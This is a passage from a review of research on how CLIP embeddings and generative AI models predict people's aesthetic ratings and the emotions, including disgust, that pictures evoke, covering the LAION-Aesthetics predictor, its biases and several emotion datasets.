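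This is weaker evidence than the correlations for technical quality. With only 15 pairs, 12 hits are consistent with a true rate of agreement anywhere from roughly 50% to 95%. The difficulty also depends on how the pairs were chosen, since telling a funeral from a birthday party is much easier than ranking two parties. Wang and colleagues show pictures that CLIP places at the two ends of a scale from beautiful to ugly, but don't report how well that scale matches AVA's votes. Hentschel and colleagues do compare CLIP's judgments with those votes.

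Wang and colleagues note that CLIP handles everyday words well enough but has trouble with photographic terms, such as "rule of thirds" (placing the subject a third of the way across the frame) or "long exposure".

### A probe that chose the training pictures for image generators

The most influential use of CLIP for aesthetics is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, had collected billions of captioned pictures from the web and wanted to find the attractive ones. Schuhmann (2022) says in the announcement, *LAION-Aesthetics*, that the predictor's models predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

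The predictor is a linear probe on the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14. Schuhmann also tried small networks with more complex architectures, and some predicted the ratings with lower error. But he kept the linear probe because he thought it ranked the pictures in the most appealing order.

The second version was trained on three sources, which Taylor and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, including an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains his method.

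| Source | Pictures | Share of the total | Average ratings per picture | Who rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 60% | 210 | DPChallenge members |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 6% | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

Most of the training pictures therefore have ratings that answer a different question from the one in the announcement. DPChallenge members were voting in a contest and were not asked how much they liked the image. For most of the other pictures, the "average" rating comes from one person. In the second source, the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of the ratings.

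LAION ran the predictor on 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. About 600 million scored 5 or more and were used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. About one in 3,800, or 625,000, scored 6.5 or more. Developers have continued to use the predictor. NVIDIA includes it in a tool for curating training data, as documented in *image.classifiers.aesthetic*. Taylor and colleagues note that some developers also use it to grade the output of image generators, which is partly circular when the generator was trained on pictures that the same predictor selected.

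### How far the predictor agrees with people

Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the predictor's scores for 20 photographs of buildings with ratings by people who had answered LAION's question. The best-fitting line was

average liking = −3.97 + 1.79 × predictor's score

with an R² of 0.24, so the predictor accounted for about a quarter of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. With 20 pictures the true correlation could be almost anything from 0.06 to 0.77, and the slope is not significantly different from 1, the value for a perfectly calibrated predictor.

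The predictor's scores ran only from 4.4 to 6.1. Over that range, the fitted line for people's average liking rises from about 4.0 to 7.1, so the predictor's scale looks compressed. Offerman found the same bunching when she plotted the scores for LAION's whole collection, where most were between 4 and 5.5. Such compression is normal for a regression and doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes a cut-off of 6.5 much more selective than it sounds.

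Offerman's main question was whether "liking" is the right thing to ask about. Ratings did not differ reliably overall whether people rated how much they liked an image, how aesthetic it was, or how much they liked its content. When people instead chose the better of two pictures, 30% of the pictures came out significantly higher or lower than in the ratings, although the overall averages matched. The matching averages are weak evidence that the two methods agree, because each choice has one winner and one loser, which fixes the average in advance. The wording of the question may therefore matter little for buildings, but the groups of raters were small and would have missed modest effects.

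### Whose taste the scores represent

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian collections. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a reflection of Western taste.

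The table by Taylor and colleagues suggests that much of the gap is between flat pictures and objects. The median score is 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, and 4.70 for medieval art, compared with 5.73 for European paintings. A museum's photograph of a vase on a plain background is a different kind of image from a painted landscape, wherever the vase comes from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap. A fair test of cultural skew would compare paintings with paintings, which the table by department doesn't allow.

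The skew in style is clearer. Among 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western art, cityscapes have a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 score above 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's or Warhol's.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism. This description fits the results for abstract paintings, but not all the others. Impressionist paintings score slightly higher than realist ones (5.89 against 5.87), woodblock prints look nothing like photographs, and Dalí, who painted impossible scenes in meticulous detail, scores lower than Picasso. A bias toward picturesque subjects, such as streets, mountains and portraits, would explain more of the pattern.

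It is also uncertain how much of this is error, because Taylor and colleagues had no human ratings of the same works. LAPIS's makers, who compiled a set of rated artworks, report that people also give abstract art lower marks on average than figurative art. The predictor may be reproducing majority taste, since LAION trained it on average ratings, which hide disagreement. AVA's makers instead published the whole distribution of votes for each photograph, because they thought a bare score hard to interpret without its context. They found that photographs with widely divided votes tended to be unconventional.

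The audit also found that pictures whose captions mention women pass the 6.5 mark more often than chance would predict, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people pass it less often. These counts compare different pictures, so they can't show what the predictor responds to.

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tried to isolate the effect of skin lightness by making the skin in 210 photographs of real faces lighter or darker in steps and leaving everything else unchanged. The LAION predictor scored photographs highest at or near their original state and lower when the skin was changed in either direction. Changing the lightness of the background instead lowered scores by about as much. The predictor seems to penalize pictures that look altered, which is consistent with the idea that it tracks photographic convention.

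In the same experiment on computer-generated faces, the predictor appeared to strongly favour darker skin. The effect was 6.5 times as large as the one on real faces and in the opposite direction. Xu notes that skin lightness is not the same as race. Another 2026 audit, which Xu summarises, used matched pictures of people from different groups and found that two other aesthetic scorers ranked White subjects highest.

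### Models that name the reasons for a score

A photographer can't tell from a probe's score what to change. In 2014, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin were already using AVA to learn named visual attributes in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) replaced CLIP-IQA's single pair of phrases with several, one of which contrasts a photo that is good because it is sharp with one that is bad because it is blurred. CLIP may have picked up opinions from captions by accident, but *VILA* (Ke, 2023) was deliberately trained on pictures paired with photographers' comments from sites such as DPChallenge.

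Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, define each concept with example photographs instead of words, which avoids CLIP's trouble with technical terms. For the rule of thirds, they take 100 photographs that people rated high on it and 100 that people rated low, and find the direction in CLIP's embedding space that best separates the two groups. A new picture's position along each direction is its score for that concept, and a weighted sum of these scores predicts the overall rating. A second step fits an ordinary linear regression on the full embedding to the error left by that prediction.

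The table gives correlations with the mean ratings on two sets of photographs, AADB and PARA. Charm, a fine-tuned vision transformer from 2025, is the most accurate model in the comparison on both.

| Model | AADB | PARA |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only (11 for AADB, 9 for PARA) | 0.701 | 0.828 |
| Concepts plus second step | 0.748 | 0.901 |
| Plain linear probe on CLIP | 0.745 | 0.903 |
| Charm | 0.767 | 0.938 |

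Eleven named concepts thus carry most of the information that a CLIP probe can use on AADB. They explain 49% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 56% for the probe. The full model is no more powerful than the probe, because both of its parts are weighted sums of the embedding's entries, and adding them gives another weighted sum. The second part can also cancel any concept's contribution to the first. The concepts-only scores are the only ones with a complete explanation, but they are less accurate than the full model's.

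The weights differ between the two sets of photographs. On AADB, interesting content has the most weight, followed by emphasis on the main object and colour, while repetition has very little. On PARA, composition has the most weight, followed by light and colour, and the raters' preference for the content has only a little. The two sets have different lists of attributes, and weight can shift between correlated attributes, so neither ranking should be treated as a general rule about what makes a photograph good. If raters also score a picture's colours higher because they like the picture, the weights will overstate the effect of colour.

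For paintings, Liu and Wagemans used 26 styles and 7 genres as concepts. On LAPIS, flower paintings had the highest weight and minimalism the lowest, in line with the preference for figurative art. Pop Art also had one of the highest weights, though the LAION predictor ranks it near the bottom of WikiArt. When they applied the same concepts to BAID, a set of 60,337 artworks, Abstract Expressionism had the largest weight, and the concepts alone reached a correlation of only 0.340. BAID's scores come from votes in monthly themed contests, so, like AVA's, they partly measure how well a picture suited the theme.

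Their comparisons also include a small version of the self-supervised network DINOv2. Its correlation is lower than the CLIP probe's on AADB (0.695 against 0.745) but nearly identical on PARA (0.904 against 0.903). The two networks differ in architecture and training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on captions. The PARA result shows, however, that a model trained without text can match CLIP's accuracy on at least one large set of rated photographs.

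## CLIP embeddings and the emotions that images evoke

Photographic datasets like AVA include an average score for each picture. Computer scientists who study evoked emotion more often label each picture with a single word, such as "fear" or "contentment", and measure how often a model chooses the same word. The meaning of this accuracy depends on how the labels were chosen.

### Where the emotion labels come from

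WEBEmo, the largest dataset in the CLIP experiments below, has labels that nobody checked by hand. In *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took 25 emotions from a psychological scheme, listed keywords for each, and searched a stock-photo site for them. They labeled each picture with the emotion whose keyword had found it, and had about 268,000 pictures after removing duplicates. The 25 emotions form six groups (anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise), which divide into positive and negative. A correct prediction on WEBEmo therefore matches the emotion linked to a search term. Whoever tagged the picture may have been thinking of the expression on someone's face rather than how a viewer would feel.

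People checked the labels in two other datasets: FI, which has 23,308 pictures from Flickr and Instagram, and *EmoSet* (2023), which has 118,102. Both use eight emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. But Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *MultiEmo-Bench* that each annotator saw one suggested emotion and judged whether the picture evoked it. Someone who feels both fear and sadness at a picture of a flood could confirm either one, so the label may not be the strongest emotion.

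Chen and colleagues relabelled 10,344 pictures from the test portions of FI and EmoSet. Twenty people per picture chose any of the eight emotions that they felt, or none. The most frequent choice matched the original label for only 48.49% of the pictures. This figure exaggerates the problem, because about half the sample consists of pictures whose label at least one of three AI models had disputed, and such pictures make up only about a quarter of the original test sets. For the full test sets, the match would lie somewhere between 48% and roughly 74%, depending on how many of the disputed labels are wrong. (This range is a calculation from the published counts.)

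Some of the mismatch comes from confusing the emotion in a picture with the emotion it evokes. Pictures originally labelled "anger" got an average of 7.24 out of twenty votes for fear and only 4.76 for anger, as one would expect if many show furious people. For more than half of all the pictures, no emotion got more than ten votes, so no single word describes what most viewers felt.

Single labels also let a model succeed by learning how the pictures were collected. Panda and colleagues trained a network on FI and tested it on a photograph of a New Orleans amusement park abandoned since Hurricane Katrina. Nine out of ten students in their laboratory recognised the picture as sad. The network classified it as amusement with 99.9% confidence, because many of FI's "amusement" pictures show amusement parks. In a test with three datasets, networks trained on one lost 23% to 25% of their accuracy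 on the others, even when classifying pictures only as positive or negative.

Average ratings from a large panel, like those in OASIS, avoid most of these problems. A model that scores well on them predicts how the panel responded, though the panel may not represent everyone.

### From zero-shot CLIP to a few trained layers

In *On the use of Vision-Language models for Visual Sentiment Analysis*, Bustos, Civit and colleagues (2023) measured how much a small amount of training on WEBEmo adds to zero-shot CLIP, which compares a picture with a phrase for each emotion and picks the closest phrase. They describe WEBEmo as manually labelled, which contradicts the account by Panda and colleagues.

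The CLIP-E models keep CLIP frozen and add two small trained layers after the image encoder. One version learns to output a score for each emotion. The other learns to move pictures closer to sentences such as "a photo that seems to express contentment", so it can later work with any list of emotions.

| Method | Positive or negative | 6 emotions | 25 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 54.31% | 29.01% | 11.38% |
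| Zero-shot CLIP | 72.45% | 38.96% | 11.25% |
| CLIP-E, one score per emotion | 80.02% | 56.42% | 40.65% |
| CLIP-E, matching sentences | 79.68% | 55.77% | 34.68% |
| MDAN, an earlier specialised network | 82.72% | 55.65% | 34.28% |

Zero-shot CLIP gets valence right for nearly three-quarters of the pictures in WEBEmo, but with 25 emotions it does slightly worse than always guessing the most common one. The comparison slightly favors that baseline, which requires knowing which emotion is most common. Knowing this helps because the labels are uneven, with more than 30,000 pictures for cheerfulness but only 629 for enthrallment. Random guessing among the 25 emotions would be right 4% of the time.

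Two trained layers raise the accuracy for 25 emotions to 40.65% without changing CLIP's features. The embedding must already contain much of what distinguishes the 25 groups of pictures, and the emotion words alone fail to extract it. But the layers may have learned which pictures a stock site returns for "optimism" instead of which pictures make people optimistic. (Bustos and colleagues noticed that WEBEmo gives positive labels to many pictures of confident men standing up.)

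They therefore tested the trained models on four other datasets. In classifying images as positive or negative, the version with one score per emotion beat zero-shot CLIP by 6 to 11 percentage points on three of them, including IAPS, a set of emotional photographs long used by psychologists. On the fourth, FI, zero-shot CLIP was slightly ahead, at 84.5% against 83.06%. With FI's eight emotions, it reached 49.97%, compared with 38.07% for the sentence-matching version. Bustos and colleagues suggest that FI has more natural scenes that evoke feelings, while WEBEmo has more people and symbols that express them.

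Accuracy on most of the other datasets peaked after one or two training passes through WEBEmo, but on WEBEmo itself it peaked after five or six. The layers apparently learned something general about pleasant and unpleasant pictures before they learned patterns specific to the stock site.

Bustos and colleagues also trained the sentence-matching layers only on factual, machine-written captions, such as one about a child sledding in the snow. Accuracy for valence on WEBEmo fell to 64.40%, well below zero-shot CLIP. Learning to match plain descriptions doesn't seem to help a model predict emotion by itself. This is consistent with the idea that CLIP learned about emotion from opinions in its original captions, but the new layers also had far less training data than CLIP.

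### One light adaptation for several kinds of judgement

Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Before You CLIP*, adjust the image encoder itself. They chose CLIP because the captions it was trained on contain opinions as well as facts. They argue that if CLIP has already learned from these opinions, a small adjustment should be enough for it to predict many kinds of human judgement. They use the same design for evoked emotion, technical image quality and memorability (how likely people are to remember a picture), but train a separate model for each.

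The adjustment is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, which training adjusts:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. Zalcher and colleagues use r = 16 and α = 8, and apply the correction to three tables in each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. Each table has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million weights, while its B and A together have 32,768. Over 24 layers, this comes to about 2.4 million trainable numbers, plus those in a small network at the end that produces the prediction.

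The table gives their main results and the variations they tried. DINOv2 and MAE are both self-supervised.

| Model | Evoked emotion (EmoSet, 8 emotions), accuracy | Quality (KonIQ-10k), rank correlation | Memorability (LaMem), rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 0.819 | 0.932 | 0.720 |
| CLIP, all weights retrained | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.618 |
| CLIP, frozen | 0.845 | 0.894 | 0.691 |
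| CLIP with LoRA | 0.853 | 0.945 | 0.741 |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 0.825 | 0.937 | 0.729 |
| MAE with LoRA | 0.768 | 0.924 | 0.699 |

CLIP with LoRA beats the best earlier system on all three tasks, but LoRA adds less than one percentage point on emotion. Frozen CLIP with a small trained network at the end already reaches 0.845 on that task, more than any earlier system in the comparison. LoRA helps much more with quality and memorability, where frozen CLIP falls short of the best earlier systems.

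Retraining all the weights gives the worst CLIP result on every task. Zalcher and colleagues think this makes the network forget what it learned from captions. But Hentschel and colleagues improved CLIP's predictions of AVA votes by retraining the whole encoder, so forgetting isn't inevitable. The learning rates that Zalcher and colleagues list are high for retraining a large network, and lower ones might have worked better.

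DINOv2, which is trained without captions, also beats the best earlier system on all three tasks when adapted in the same way. CLIP leads it by 2.8 percentage points on emotion, and this lead may come from CLIP's captions or from its different training pictures.

EmoSet's labels may also favour CLIP. Bergeron, Dhossou and colleagues (2026) report in *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* that EmoSet's makers used emotion keywords to search the web for pictures, and that people then verified a subset. CLIP was trained on captions from the web, so its training included the kind of association between words and pictures that produced the labels.

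Part of the 85% accuracy on EmoSet probably reflects how the dataset's makers assigned labels rather than what viewers feel. According to the estimate above, the emotion that viewers choose most often matches the original label for at most about three-quarters of the pictures in EmoSet and FI together. Unless EmoSet's labels are much better than FI's, a model that perfectly predicted viewers' most common choice would score below 85% on EmoSet.

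The quality scores are easier to interpret because they are averages over many raters. When CLIP with LoRA is trained on KonIQ-10k and tested on new pictures from LIVE-itW, its quality predictions reach a rank correlation of 0.875, compared with 0.821 for the best earlier system. Zalcher and colleagues ran a similar test for memorability, but not for emotion.

### Valence and arousal in pictures of buildings

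*Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments* (Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues, 2026) presents EMOIS, a dataset of 1,544 photographs of places such as offices, living rooms, shrines and factories. It excludes pictures with people or text. About 120 Japanese adults rated each picture for valence on a seven-point scale, and about 120 others rated it for arousal. The averages from random halves of the raters correlate at 0.975 for valence and 0.937 for arousal.

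A linear probe fitted to embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/16 explains 86.5% of the variance in valence and 80.7% in arousal. It was tested on the fifth of the images left out of the fit, and this was repeated with 100 different splits. Correcting for noise by the classical method raises the figures to about 88% and 83%. A vision transformer of the same size, trained on category labels, explains 77.6% and 74.5% before correction, and an older ResNet-50 explains 70.7% and 67.9%.

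All three networks predict valence better than arousal, whereas the average object-recognition network predicted arousal better on OASIS. Valence may be easier to predict for rooms without people, because a viewer can see that a room is derelict without working out what is happening in it.

Yonekura and colleagues also asked whether pictures whose embeddings are close together have similar emotion ratings. A linear probe can't answer this, because it can give a large weight to a few useful numbers in the embedding and ignore the rest. So they looked at the distances between embeddings, with no fitted weights.

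One of their measures is Moran's I, which geographers use to test whether neighbouring places are alike. For each picture i, let zᵢ be its rating minus the average rating of all pictures, and let mᵢ be the average of z over its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. Then

I = Σᵢ zᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ zᵢ²

Suppose four pictures have ratings of 6, 5, 3 and 2, so z is 2, 1, −1 and −2, and each has one neighbour. If the two pleasant pictures are neighbours and so are the two unpleasant ones, I is 8/10, or 0.8. If the 6 is next to the 2 and the 5 is next to the 3, I is −1. In a large set where position and rating are unrelated, I would be close to zero.

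In CLIP's embedding of the EMOIS pictures, Moran's I is 0.826 for valence and 0.590 for arousal. Geary's C, which uses the squared differences between neighbours' ratings, also shows that these ratings are more alike for valence than for arousal. Across all pairs of pictures, the distance between two embeddings has a rank correlation of 0.339 with the difference in valence and 0.201 with the difference in arousal. These correlations are low partly because two equally pleasant rooms can look very different.

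The embedding is less organised by arousal than by valence, but it still contains information about arousal, since the probe predicts it well. Exciting rooms seem to lie in several separate regions, while valence changes more smoothly from one side of the embedding to the other.

I is more even across valence and arousal on OASIS than on EMOIS. In samples of 800 pictures from each dataset, it is 0.700 for valence and 0.740 for arousal on OASIS, compared with 0.815 and 0.566 on EMOIS. Yonekura and colleagues suggest that arousal differs because OASIS has whole groups of arousing pictures, such as violent, sexual and threatening scenes, whereas how arousing a room is may depend on a combination of features. They call this speculative because the datasets also differ in their raters and in the spread of their ratings, with more than half of the EMOIS pictures rated both pleasant and calm.

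The search terms used to find the pictures included "derelict" as well as "office" and "café". Pictures of derelict rooms look alike and are presumably unpleasant, so including a group of them may also have raised I for valence. The result may therefore partly reflect the choice of pictures rather than how CLIP represents emotion in general.

Comparing CLIP with the label-trained transformer on the same pictures avoids this problem. Yonekura and colleagues predicted each picture's rating by averaging the ratings of its five nearest neighbours in each model's embedding. For valence, the predictions correlate with the actual ratings at 0.914 for CLIP and 0.877 for the transformer. For arousal, the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.799 and 0.805. If captions caused the difference, rather than CLIP's larger training collection, they helped predict how pleasant a room feels but hardly helped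 predict how stimulating it is.

### Abstract art, where there is little to recognise

In all these datasets, a model can do well by recognising what a picture shows. *Decoding Emotions in Abstract Art* (Widhoelzl and Takmaz, 2024) tested CLIP on FeelingBlue, a collection of abstract art that rules this out because its makers excluded works with identifiable objects, such as flowers. Annotators saw four pictures at a time, chose the one that most evoked a given emotion, and explained their choice in writing. Widhoelzl and Takmaz labelled each of 901 pictures with the emotion for which annotators had chosen it most often: anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness.

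Zero-shot CLIP did poorly, with an accuracy of only 11% to 14% when given bare emotion words, depending on model size. The best result, 29.12%, came from the larger model with phrases written for art, such as "an image that evokes a sense of fiery intensity" for anger. Random guessing would give 20%, but always answering "disgust" would give 35.4%.

The embeddings contain more information than these results suggest. Widhoelzl and Takmaz also predicted each test picture's emotion from the labels of the ten training pictures closest to it in the smaller model's embedding. This was right for 47.51% of the about 180 test pictures. With so few pictures, the true accuracy could be from roughly 40% to 55%, but it is still clearly better than always answering "disgust".

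It is hard to judge how good 47.51% is. Annotators had to pick one picture out of every four, even if none made them angry, so some labels may reflect very weak feelings. Annotators picked one painting five times for anger and three times for fear, and Widhoelzl and Takmaz labeled it as anger. They don't report how often a second panel would choose the same labels, which would show how well any model could do.

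CLIP identified emotions more accurately from the annotators' written explanations than from the pictures. Its text encoder, which compared each explanation with single emotion words, identified the right emotion for 45.04% of them. That is still low, given that some explanations name the emotion outright. Others say little more than that the picture has black and red shapes, from which even a human reader couldn't reliably infer an emotion.

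The results of Sadeghi and colleagues for abstract paintings suggest that colour should matter more when a picture shows no objects. In FeelingBlue, however, the familiar links between colours and emotions are fairly weak. Happy pictures are often orange, white or yellow, and frightening ones often include black. But the anger group has only slightly more red pictures than the happiness group, and happy pictures are blue more often than sad ones are.

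CLIP's labels follow the familiar links between colours and emotions more closely than people's do, although CLIP labelled most of the blue pictures as fear and only one picture of any colour as sadness. With the written explanations, CLIP also linked red to anger, blue to sadness, and green and brown to disgust more strongly than the annotators had. CLIP may have learned these links as conventions from captions, while viewers also respond to shapes, lines and texture. Widhoelzl and Takmaz reduced each painting to its dominant colour, so their analysis would miss any emotion that comes from a combination of colours.

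## Disgust and other named emotions

The usual triggers of disgust, such as rotten food, vomit and open wounds, are easy to see in a photograph, whereas abstract paintings give a model little to recognise. But psychologists used to describe disgust mainly as protection against swallowing something harmful, which ties it to taste and smell, and many now see it as a wider defence against infection. A model cannot taste food or catch a disease, so if it predicts disgust accurately, it must rely on what the triggers look like or on what people have written about them.

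### Two picture sets made for disgust

*The DIsgust-RelaTed-Images (DIRTI) database* (Haberkamp, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2017) presents 240 disgusting pictures in six categories: food, animals, body products, injuries and infections, death, and hygiene. Each category also has ten matched neutral pictures, for a total of 300. Two hundred people aged 18 to 75 rated the pictures for disgust, fear, valence and arousal on nine-point scales.

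For the DIRTI pictures, disgust is almost the same as unpleasantness. Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues (2020), in *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures*, found a rank correlation of −0.97 between disgust and valence ratings. Disgust also correlated with arousal (0.90) and fear (0.73). Perfect valence predictions alone would therefore be enough to rank the pictures by disgust almost correctly.

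Redies and colleagues also measured 13 simple properties of each picture, including its average colour, symmetry and density of edges. Across DIRTI and four other picture sets, these properties explained only 6% to 20% of the variance in valence and arousal. Since disgust follows valence closely in DIRTI, these properties alone probably can't predict disgust well either, and a model would also have to recognise what the picture shows.

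Culpepper, Havlíček and colleagues (2018), in *Visually Activating Pathogen Disgust*, built a smaller set, C-DIS, around matched pairs. They asked people in English, Czech and Spanish to name the five most disgusting things they could think of. After removing duplicates, they had other people rate the answers, kept the most disgusting ones that involved a risk of infection, and chose 20 to photograph. They staged 19 of the scenes, eight with help from special-effects artists, and used a real dead squirrel for the other.

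Each picture has a match that is as similar as possible but shows no sign of infection. A filthy toilet, for example, is paired with a clean one. The 127 raters gave the contaminated scenes an average of 5.05 and their matches 1.58. The article describes the scale as running from 0 to 6, but five of the pictures average more than 6, so it presumably ran from 1 to 7.

Nobody appears to have tested CLIP or any other contrastive model on the ratings in DIRTI or C-DIS, or on the disgust ratings in NAPS, a larger set of emotional photographs. The closest experiment is in *Disturbing Image Detection Using LMM-Elicited Emotion Embeddings* (2024), which used CLIP's image embeddings to detect disturbing pictures. Accuracy improved with the addition of CLIP text embeddings of a description of each picture and of the emotions it evokes, both written by a generative model. But "disturbing" is a broader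 category than "disgusting", and the labels record only whether a picture is disturbing, not how disturbing it is. Widhoelzl and Takmaz also included disgust among the five emotions in their test of CLIP on abstract art, but those pictures had no recognisable triggers.

The accuracy figures below therefore come mostly from generative models and don't show how much information about disgust a CLIP embedding contains.

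### Ratings of disgust by generative models

*Visual Affect Analysis*, by Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, compared 16 generative models with human ratings on three sets of pictures: 692 from IAPS, which psychologists have long used; 504 from NAPS; and the 480 in LAI-GAI, which were AI-generated to evoke 12 emotions. Roughly 40 to 70 people had rated each picture.

All 16 models named the strongest emotion each picture would evoke. Seven of them also rated how strongly an average person would feel each emotion. The models received a definition of each emotion but no examples of human ratings. Each of the seven rated every picture 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and the researchers compared its average with the human average. The table gives the mean correlation for the seven models.

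| Rating | LAI-GAI | IAPS | NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fear | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Sadness | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Joy or happiness | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Anger | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Surprise | not rated | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Arousal | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The models predict disgust well, but no better than fear, sadness or happiness. They predict arousal much less accurately, partly because people disagree about it more. On LAI-GAI, the average arousal ratings of two halves of the panel correlate at only 0.69, compared with 0.98 for disgust.

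Nowicki and colleagues treat the correlation between two halves of the panel as the ceiling for any model. As with the noise correction discussed at the start, a perfect predictor could exceed this. If r is the correlation between the halves, such a predictor would correlate with the full panel's averages at

√(2r / (1 + r))

The table applies both ceilings to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that had the highest average correlation on IAPS and NAPS and tied for the highest on LAI-GAI. The last column is recalculated from the published figures.

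| Rating | Agreement between halves | Gemini 3 Flash | Share of published ceiling | Share of classical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust, LAI-GAI | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98% | 96% |
| Disgust, IAPS | 0.97 | 0.86 | 89% | 87% |
| Arousal, LAI-GAI | 0.69 | 0.39 | 56% | 43% |
| Arousal, IAPS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 61% |

According to the article's main text, the best model reaches "over 98%" of human agreement for disgust, sadness and valence. That is roughly right for LAI-GAI but not for IAPS, where the figures in the supplement are 89% for disgust and 90% for the other two. The gap for disgust is wider when measured by squared correlations, with Gemini 3 Flash leaving about 8% of the variance unexplained on LAI-GAI and about 26% on IAPS.

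### Telling disgust from other emotions

Naming the strongest emotion is a harder task, because the model has to decide whether a mutilated body is more disgusting than frightening or sad. Nowicki and colleagues score it with F1, which falls when a model misses disgusting pictures and also when it calls other pictures disgusting. On IAPS, disgust was the strongest emotion for 67 pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 87 pictures as disgusting and was right about 47 of them, so its F1 is

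2 × 47 / (67 + 87) = 0.61

This is the best score for disgust on IAPS. The 16 models average 0.49 on that dataset, compared with 0.76 on LAI-GAI and 0.73 on NAPS.

The models rate disgust well on IAPS but label it poorly. This can happen because most of the pictures in the set are pleasant, with happiness as the strongest emotion for 372 of the 692. Giving all the pleasant pictures a low disgust rating accounts for much of a model's correlation, even if the model has trouble with the unpleasant ones. The labels depend much more on the unpleasant pictures, where a small difference between the average ratings for disgust and fear can determine which label is correct.

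*Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. GPT-4o and two other models rated pictures from NAPS. For the six named emotions, GPT-4o was least accurate on the pictures whose human ratings varied most (its error correlated with the spread of the ratings at 0.69). People largely agree that a kitten is not disgusting, and a model needs little understanding of disgust to give it the lowest rating.

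The models also tend to overestimate how strongly people react. Romeo and Testolin found the same with GPT-4o, especially for pictures that evoke strong emotions. In the benchmark by Nowicki and colleagues, the average error for disgust is 0.59 points on LAI-GAI and 1.03 on NAPS, which both use seven-point scales, and 1.05 on IAPS, which uses a nine-point scale.

Prompt wording affects the size of these errors more than the order of the pictures. When Nowicki and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 to use the top of the scale sparingly, its average error on IAPS across all ratings fell from 1.41 to 1.17, while the average correlation changed little, from 0.706 to 0.696. The same instruction slightly increased the errors of a smaller Qwen model. Describing an individual rater in the prompt had small, inconsistent effects. A linear probe has much less trouble with scale because fitting it to human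 ratings also sets the level of its predictions.

### Whether a visible trigger makes an emotion easier to predict

Disgust and fear are easier to predict than arousal and surprise. Nowicki and colleagues argue that this is because disgust and fear have reliable visible triggers, while surprise depends on what the viewer expected and anger often depends on who is to blame.

Results from the weaker models suggest that predicting disgust takes less inference than predicting surprise. Across the seven models, correlations for disgust on NAPS range only from 0.80 to 0.92, with the small Qwen model at 0.84. For surprise, they range from 0.15 for the same small model to 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash. Since both models saw the same photographs, the photographs must contain enough information to predict surprise fairly well, and the small model failed to use it.

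But sadness is a problem for the explanation. The definition given to the models mentions disappointment, grief and hopelessness, none of which has a trigger as plain as a maggot. Yet the models predict sadness about as well as disgust, and on NAPS slightly better. Romeo and Testolin found a similar pattern. GPT-4o's agreement with people on NAPS was 0.87 for sadness and 0.85 for disgust, but only 0.74 for fear. (These are intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement between raters.)

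A simpler explanation may be that disgust, fear, sadness and happiness all follow valence closely, so a model that can tell pleasant from unpleasant pictures needs little else to score well on each of them. Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, so valence helps less in predicting it. Anger doesn't fit this explanation as well, but few pictures evoke it strongly, and it is the top emotion for only seven of the NAPS pictures.

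The instructions may also partly explain the low scores for arousal. For NAPS, Nowicki and colleagues gave the models a definition of arousal that describes a scale from 1 to 9, but according to the methods section, the models answered from 1 to 7. Romeo and Testolin used the same nine-point scale as the human raters, from "relaxed" to "aroused", and GPT-4o's agreement was 0.85, the same as for disgust. They also used a different model and more of the NAPS pictures, so wording is only one possible reason for the better result.

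The choice of pictures also makes disgust seem more visual than it is in life. When Culpepper and colleagues chose what to photograph, they dropped bad smells in general and the crunch of biting into cartilage, because a picture can't convey them. Any set of disgusting photographs leaves out such triggers, so high accuracy on these sets shows that models recognise the kinds of disgust that a photograph can evoke.

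### Fear of spiders

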